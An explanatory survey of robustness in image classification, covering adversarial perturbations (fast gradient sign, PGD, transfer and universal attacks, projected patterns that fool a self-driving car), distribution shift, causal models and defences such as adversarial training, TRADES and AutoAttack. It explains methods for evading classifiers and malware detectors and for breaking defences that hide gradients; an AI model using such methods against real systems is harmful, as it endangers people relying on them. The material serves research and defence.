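# Adversarial perturbations, unfamiliar scenes and causal approaches to robust image classification

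## What an image classifier learns and what robustness means

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as kinds of animal or road sign. The programs that do this best are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. A network can score very well on photographs it was not trained on and still fail on others that people find easy. Most of the research has focused on two such failures. In one, tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels produce a wrong label. In the other, the network mislabels a familiar object in surroundings where the training photographs rarely showed it. Some researchers trace both failures to a lack of causal structure in what the networks learn, and propose classifiers based on explicit assumptions about how images and labels arise.

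### From pixels to a label

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) treats an image as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per pixel. A colour image needs three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a photograph 224 pixels on a side (a common input size) becomes a vector of 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness, with adjacent levels 1/255 of the full range apart.

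A classifier is a function $g$ that takes such a vector $x$ and returns one score for each category. The network's last step usually rescales the scores to positive numbers that sum to one. Researchers call these numbers confidences, and the category with the highest confidence becomes the label. Because confidences come from this rescaling, a confidence of 99% does not necessarily mean that labels with that confidence are right 99 times in 100.

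Training picks the function. Take $n$ photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a loss $L(y, g(x))$ that grows as the scores get worse. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct category: about 0.1 if that confidence is 90%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the function with the smallest average loss on the training examples:

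$$\hat{g} = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, g(x_i))$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of functions that the network can compute as its weights vary. No term in the formula stands for an object or a background, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers the average.

### What a test score covers

Developers hold back part of the collection as test images, and the share of these that the classifier labels correctly is its test accuracy. The number is informative because of an assumption: training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution $P$ over pairs of image and label. (Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed.) Under that assumption the average loss on the test images approaches the true expected loss,

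$$R_P(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[L(y, g(x))\right]$$

and accuracy settles quickly too. With 10,000 test images, the measured accuracy will usually lie within about one percentage point of the true one.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that benchmark builders can make the assumption true simply by shuffling one collection and splitting it in two. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) write in *Beyond generalization* that outside a benchmark, the assumption rests mostly on knowledge of the field, because checking it statistically with such high-dimensional data would require vast numbers of samples.

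A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training images and the one that produced the test images. We write $P^\dagger$ for the new distribution. The quantity of interest is then $R_{P^\dagger}(g)$, which cannot be inferred from a score on images from $P$ without an assumption about how $P^\dagger$ relates to $P$. For example, two classifiers that give the same label to every photograph $P$ can produce will have identical scores on any test set drawn from $P$, but they may disagree on every photograph that $P$ never produces, and at most one of them is right each time. Training data don't determine how a classifier will label those photographs either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit a finite training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control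 over which one the optimisation finds.

The gap can cause serious problems in practice. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system that graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It had matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

### A panda and a cow

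The best-known example of the first failure comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record, using a calculation on the network under attack to choose between up and down. The network was GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. It labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people see no difference between the two (figures from the picture's caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists). A change of this kind is called an adversarial perturbation.

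The usual example of the second failure is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) sent photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. For a third photograph, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and these cows differ in more than their surroundings, so Beery and colleagues then ran a controlled test with fixed wildlife cameras.

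Both pictures violate the same-distribution assumption, but in different ways. To make the panda picture, someone searched among images very close to the original for the one that would most mislead a particular network. Such an input would almost never occur by accident. The cow on the beach was photographed with no classifier in mind. Its pixels are very different from those of the pasture picture, although the animal is the same.

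### Robust to what

"Robust" sounds like a property that a classifier has or lacks. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call it a relative measure of performance instead, and Freiesleben and Grote work out what it is relative to. A claim of robustness has to name four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of permitted changes to the modifier, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. With target $T$, modifier $M$, domain $D_M$ and tolerance $\alpha$, the claim is that

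$$d(T, \; T \mid do(M = m)) \leq \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target and $do(M = m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ from outside. For the panda, the target is the classifier's accuracy, the modifier is the pixel values, and the domain is every change up to some limit $\epsilon$ per pixel, the perturbation budget. For the cow, the modifier is the scene and the domain is a list of places. Nothing in the definition links the two domains, so success on one is no evidence about the other without a further argument.

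Stability alone is a poor goal, however. A classifier that guesses at random has the same accuracy on pastures and beaches, and meets the definition with a tolerance near zero. It makes more sense to ask how well the classifier performs over the stated set of changes. For an attack and for a shift, that question leads to two different formulas:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(y, g(x + \delta))\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{P^\dagger \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P^\dagger}\left[L(y, g(x))\right]$$

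In the first formula, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different change for each image. In the second formula, the maximum is outside the average, so the worst case is a single distribution from a set $\mathcal{P}$, and the classifier is tested on ordinary images from it, both easy and hard. Schölkopf and colleagues define $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of distributions that result from a given set of causal interventions. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) likewise takes the worst case over the interventions that the modeller considers plausible. Someone has to choose that set, and the guarantee does not cover changes they leave out.

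Hornischer proves that a classifier cannot be robust to small changes at every image unless it gives every image the same label. The proof assumes that any realistic image can turn into any other by gradual steps while still looking realistic. Suppose that a classifier labels one image "2" and another "3", and that its label never changes between images closer than $\epsilon$. By the assumption, a chain of realistic images links the two, with neighbours closer than $\epsilon$. The first image is labelled "2", so its neighbour is too, and so on to the last image, which contradicts the label "3". In practice, researchers measure robust accuracy on a finite set of test images, as the share that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack they tried, and accept that the label may change for images near a boundary.

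### Core, spurious and nuisance

The cow example suggests that the service relied on grass. Researchers call grass a spurious feature here and the cow's own shape a core feature. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as always part of the object, and spurious features as tending to occur with the object without being part of it, such as fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. They asked paid volunteers to sort 1,160 features that a network used for 232 ImageNet categories, and the majority judged 160 of them spurious. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the corresponding regions of the photographs and measured how much a standard network's accuracy fell. For the category "drake", noise on any of the spurious features cut accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features cut it by less than 5%, a difference that the network's ordinary accuracy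 does not reveal.

Whether a feature is part of the object is only one test for a spurious correlation, and other tests can give different answers. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, that is, if it comes from chance or from a third variable that causes both of the correlated variables. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few use a formal causal definition. Most call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does social harm. The statistical and practical tests can disagree, as in Bell and Wang's example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and good for prediction.

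A classifier that has to work in new places needs features with a stable relation to the label. A spurious feature, in this sense, predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. A core feature belongs to the object and keeps its relation to the label. Grass is a convenient example of a spurious feature because it is neither part of the object nor reliably related to the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes correlations by origin. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds exists in nature. If a signature happens to appear on the pictures of one kind of bird, that correlation comes from how the data was collected. Collecting more photographs with more care could remove the correlation with the signature but would only reproduce the one with water.

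A nuisance factor is anything that affects the image but not the correct label. Beery and colleagues list poor lighting, motion blur, small or distant animals, obstruction by bushes, camouflage and odd perspectives as nuisance factors in their wildlife camera images. Such factors make images harder to classify, but they need not predict the label. Dim light is only a nuisance if cows and camels appear in it equally often, but if all the camels stood in bright sun, brightness would also become a spurious feature.

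### Seeing a background and setting it

To say exactly what goes wrong with the cow, one needs a way to write down where the correlation between animal and background came from. A structural causal model does this. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes plus some random noise, and one draws it as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Take three variables: the animal $A$, the background $B$ and the photograph $X$. Arrows run from $A$ to $X$ and from $B$ to $X$, since both affect the pixels. $A$ and $B$ go together because of something the photograph does not record, the place $L$ where the photographer went. In equations, with $U$ for the noise terms:

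$$A := f_A(L, U_A), \qquad B := f_B(L, U_B), \qquad X := f_X(A, B, U_X)$$

The sign $:=$ means that a change on the right alters the left, but not the reverse. $L$ is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) describe a confounder in ImageNet, where a hidden variable, the animal's environment, causes trees and branches to appear in photographs of birds.

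Suppose the photographer takes 500 pictures on a farm, 475 of cows and 25 of gulls, all against pasture, and 500 on the coast, 25 of cows and 475 of gulls, all against a beach. Seeing a beach means selecting the 500 pictures that have one. Of these, 25 show a cow, so $P(A = \text{cow} \mid B = \text{beach})$ is 5%. Setting the background to a beach, which is an intervention, would mean hanging a beach backdrop behind every animal in both places. In the model, this replaces the equation for $B$ with $B := \text{beach}$, which deletes the arrow from $L$ to $B$, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The animals stay the same, so $P(A = \text{cow} \mid do(B = \text{beach}))$ is 500 in 1,000, or 50%.

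A classifier that ERM fits to the original thousand pictures learns from observation. The rule "beach, therefore gull" is right for 95% of those pictures, so the beach is a useful clue. Kaddour and colleagues say that relying on such clues is a feature of these models, not a bug. The same rule is right half the time when the backdrop is up.

The answer depends on the arrows in the causal graph, which we may not be able to infer from the data. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks and birth rates, which correlate across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, we can't distinguish these three graphs by observing only those two quantities, however many observations we collect. The same problem arises with animals and backgrounds. If sowing pasture led farmers to buy cows, there would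 be an arrow from $B$ to $A$, and setting the background would change the animals too.

The distinction between correlation and causation also matters for measuring robustness. Photographers use long exposures in dim light, so a classifier's low accuracy on long-exposure pictures may be due to either the exposure or the lighting. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the effect of a factor $V$ as the difference in expected accuracy between $do(V = \tilde{v})$ and $do(V = v)$, as if every image had been taken at both settings. If the data record the lighting and the other relevant factors, researchers can estimate this difference from ordinary photographs by comparing long and short exposures under the same light.

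Both failures can be represented in the graph. Setting the background $B$ to a beach can produce a picture of a cow on a beach. An adversarial perturbation leaves the animal, the background and the place unchanged and alters the last equation to $X := f_X(A, B, U_X) + \delta$. In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues treat attacks of this kind as interventions on the image itself. But $\delta$ also depends on the classifier, which is not one of the causes of the photograph.

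## Small chosen perturbations and training against them

An adversarial perturbation depends on the classifier because the attacker computes it from the classifier. Two groups published ways to compute such perturbations in 2013, one working on computer security and the other on deep networks for photographs.

### The discovery

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), the security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how easily someone could disguise a malicious file. The detector they considered gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. The attacker starts with a malicious file that the detector catches, then computes the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score rises with each feature of the file. The attacker changes the features by a small step in the direction that lowers the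 score fastest, and repeats. If the altered file is more than a set distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. Biggio and colleagues applied this method to handwritten digits and to detectors of malicious PDF files, and found the detectors easy to evade. The method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including older ones such as support vector machines.

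Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label of their choice. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted to solve

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \underset{k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; g_k(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the vector $\delta$, $g_k$ is the score for category $k$, and the last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between black (0) and full brightness (1). An exact solution is too hard to compute. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of $\delta$ and the loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weight until they had about the smallest change that still worked.

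They found such a perturbation for every image they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, classify a varied set of photographs as "ostrich" by adding changes that are hard to see. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

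*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes this contrast geometrically. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more per label. From a typical photograph, the nearest border is far away in most directions but almost always very close in a few. Random noise almost never points in one of those few directions, but an attacker can compute one.

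### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the misclassified images sit in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which also gave them a much faster attack. Take a classifier with a single linear score $w^\top x$, the sum of the pixel values each multiplied by a weight, where a positive score means one label and a negative score the other. A perturbation changes the score to

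$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The pixels contribute separately, so the best choice is to lower every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raise every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, which gives $\delta = -\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$. If there are $n$ pixels and the average absolute value of the weights is $m$, the score falls by $\epsilon m n$.

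With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.02 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, each pixel moves the score by only 0.0002 on average. But all 10,000 move it the same way, so the score falls by 2, enough to turn +1 into −1 and reverse the label. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or about 0.02 (for weights of similar size). The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 100 times as far as random noise does, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

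A neural network isn't linear, but for small changes a linear approximation is often good. Let $\nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To raise the loss as much as possible under the approximation, the attacker uses

$$\delta = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, g(x))\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which was used to make the panda picture. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

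Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are too close to linear, and it is reasonable evidence that linearity is sufficient for the failure. But the worst-case change in the score is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so it depends on the weights as well as the number of pixels, and it would be smaller if most of the weights were near zero. This leaves open why training produces weights that spread over so many pixels. One proposal is that the networks learn real patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse.

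### Taking many small steps

The fast gradient sign method uses the slope of the loss at the original image. In a curved function the slope changes along the way, so one big step can overshoot or head in a direction that stops being useful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the slope after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, g(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

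Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. An attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$, according to the sign of its gradient.
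4. Project back into the budget, and into the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so it can range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105 and then 107. The next step takes it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

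Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories. A network they had trained to resist attacks correctly classified 56.1% of the test images under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

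PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since it could get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses. But there could still be a harmful perturbation that gradients don't lead to, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true figure.

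### Attacks without the network, the image or the file

So far the attacker has had full access to the network, which is called the white-box setting. Often this isn't necessary, because perturbations transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for a network with two layers of 200 units and gave the resulting images to a network with two layers of 100 units, which mislabelled 20.3% of them. When they computed perturbations for the smaller network instead, the larger one mislabelled 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, compute perturbations for it and use them against the target. If the attacker can query the target, Biggio and colleagues suggest using its answers to label the substitute's training data. Transfer is weaker than direct attack, however, and depends on the substitute. The resistant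 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy when the 7-step attack images came from a separately trained copy. When the images came from a copy with ordinary training, it kept 86.0%, against 87.3% on clean images.

Some perturbations also work on many images at once. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one fixed, almost invisible pattern, added to any natural photograph, will change the network's label with high probability. The same pattern also works well on other networks. In the notation of the worst-case formulas, the attacker now looks for

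$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[L(y, g(x+\delta))\right]$$

with the maximum outside the average, since one $\delta$ has to serve for all images. This is a harder task for the attacker, but once it is done, the attacker no longer needs to see the photograph or do any further calculation. That such patterns exist also tells us something about the borders between labels. If the border near each photograph had its own unrelated orientation, no single direction could cross most of them.

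Attackers who can't edit the image file can print or project a pattern in front of the camera. They can't control individual pixels this way, and the pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. But it need not be invisible, because people ignore many odd markings. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving car's perception system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The system estimates distance from two cameras rather than classifying images, so its weakness is related but not the same. Repeated patterns cause errors because the system has to match points between the two views. According to Rampazzi, ordinary striped objects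 such as fences can have the same effect without an attacker.

### Adversarial training

One defence is to add attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by averaging the loss on each clean image with the loss on its fast-gradient-sign version. On MNIST, the error rate on these attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, it is

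$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(y, g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum, which is the trainer's. For each small batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to start afresh each time because perturbations that worked on the old weights may no longer work on the new ones.

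Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this procedure makes progress on the min–max problem. For smooth functions, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Support for the method therefore comes mostly from experiments, in which the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training.

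Training against a weak attack can make a network seem robust when it isn't. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign images learn to handle the narrow set of perturbations that this attack produces but have no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. In their experiments, some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

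Adversarial training is also typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). It covers only the perturbations that the trainer chose. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is not guaranteed to resist larger changes, or changes of a different kind, such as large alterations to a few pixels.

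### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the large network of Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% of clean images right after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to control this trade. They split the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

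$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share that the network gets wrong with no attack. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a border, so that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(y, g_\theta(x)\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x), g_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

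The left term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right term replaces the correct label with the network's confidences on the clean image, so it penalises the network for giving different answers to the clean and perturbed images, whether or not the answer is right. The factor $1/\lambda$ weights this penalty. The right term needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled photographs.

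With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the trade between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Divide a line into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. The example works because the correct label changes within the attacker's budget, whereas researchers choose a small budget for photographs so that the correct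 label should stay the same. The example therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle, but the evidence that they conflict for photographs comes from experiments like the one with $\lambda$, whose results may partly reflect limited data or small networks.

### Why so many published defences failed

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and most of the others did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attack at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The four they broke on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The defence of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two that did not rely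 on hiding gradients, kept 47%.

A defence can hide the gradient by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change, still within the budget, can cross a rounding threshold and reach the classifier, so harmful perturbations still exist even though PGD can no longer find them.

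Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which gradients become useless, and a way round each:

- If the defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, pretends that the step leaves the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.
- Some defences randomly resize or otherwise alter the image before classification, so that each gradient reflects one random draw. Here the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
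- Other defences run the image through a long loop of calculations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can then search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop has no effect.

They also listed five warning signs that would be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack were working properly: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks; attacks without access to the network beat attacks with it; an unlimited perturbation budget fails to bring accuracy to zero; random search finds harmful perturbations that gradient attacks miss; and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the five signs don't cover every case, particularly for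 defences that inject random noise into the network.

Even without any trick in the defence, a badly tuned attack can overstate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of the errors to two features of ordinary PGD: its fixed step size and its loss. With the usual loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

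where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for category $i$ and $p_i$ is its confidence after rescaling. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other confidences are close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. At some point the computer rounds the result to exactly zero. A defender could bring this about by multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000, which changes no label and makes the network no harder to fool. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Simply dividing its raw scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

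### What AutoAttack and adaptive attacks test

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a defender could no longer choose a weak attack, by accident or otherwise. It combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and continue from the best image found so far. One of these uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss based on

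$$\frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k \; - \; z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} \; - \; z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

where $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the rescaling trick has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all: it tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, so hiding the gradient is no protection against it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

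Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is the same for every defence, which is also its weakness. To build an adaptive attack, researchers first study how a particular defence works and where it might break. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

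The effect of adaptive attacks varies a lot between defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the strongest known attack. One defence replaces the network's usual internal functions with a rule that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. A network with this defence has 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% under a different set of attacks. An adaptive attack reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16%. For plain adversarially trained networks, the two RobustBench figures are usually within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

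Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network whose builders can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for 32.24% of the test images. AutoAttack measures its robust accuracy at 32.64%, so the true figure is known almost exactly. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### How far the defences have come

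Most comparisons use CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The table gives some of the results on RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (budget about 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with extra photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
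| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES row also shows why a varied test is useful. Zhang and colleagues had attacked their network with 1,000 steps of PGD and measured 56.43% accuracy, more than three points above the leaderboard figure.

Four published defences near the bottom of the same leaderboard have robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%, no better in practice than ordinary training. MeanSparse, at the top, adds an extra operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it in second place.

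These large gains have come mostly from adversarial training with bigger networks and more images. Still, an attacker can make the best network on the leaderboard fail on about one image in four, and progress has stalled. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that the newest model there dates from 2024.

ImageNet has a thousand categories and much larger photographs, and the usual budget is half as big, 4/255. Bunzel collected the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench and found an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. A MeanSparse network has the highest robust accuracy, 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack. Judging by what happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, an adapted attack would probably lower it by a few points.

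### More data, larger networks and misleading images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), the study behind the top CIFAR-10 entry, examined whether further scaling could lead to full robustness. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. Robust accuracy rises with both network size and data but levels off near 90%, according to the summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025). Better synthetic images also make the training more efficient.

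The ceiling exists partly because some of the attacked images mislead people too. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels on a side, and a change of 8/255 at every pixel can sometimes make the object hard to recognise. Marking the classifier wrong on such an image makes little sense, because the original label is no longer clearly correct. So 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. Ambiguous images don't account for the whole shortfall, though, since the best network is still about 16 points below the level where the trend flattens.

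Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether using more images in ordinary training is enough to make networks more robust. They compared 36 networks, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and measured how often altering an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Ten times more data was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points in this failure rate, and a network ten times larger with a drop of 13.39 points. But larger networks also tend to have larger training sets. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.53. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many.

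Unlike PGD perturbations, these alterations were made without access to the network and with no limit on the size of the change. They included changes of colour, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions. The results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to small chosen perturbations. An ordinary network can do well on all of these alterations and still have a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack.

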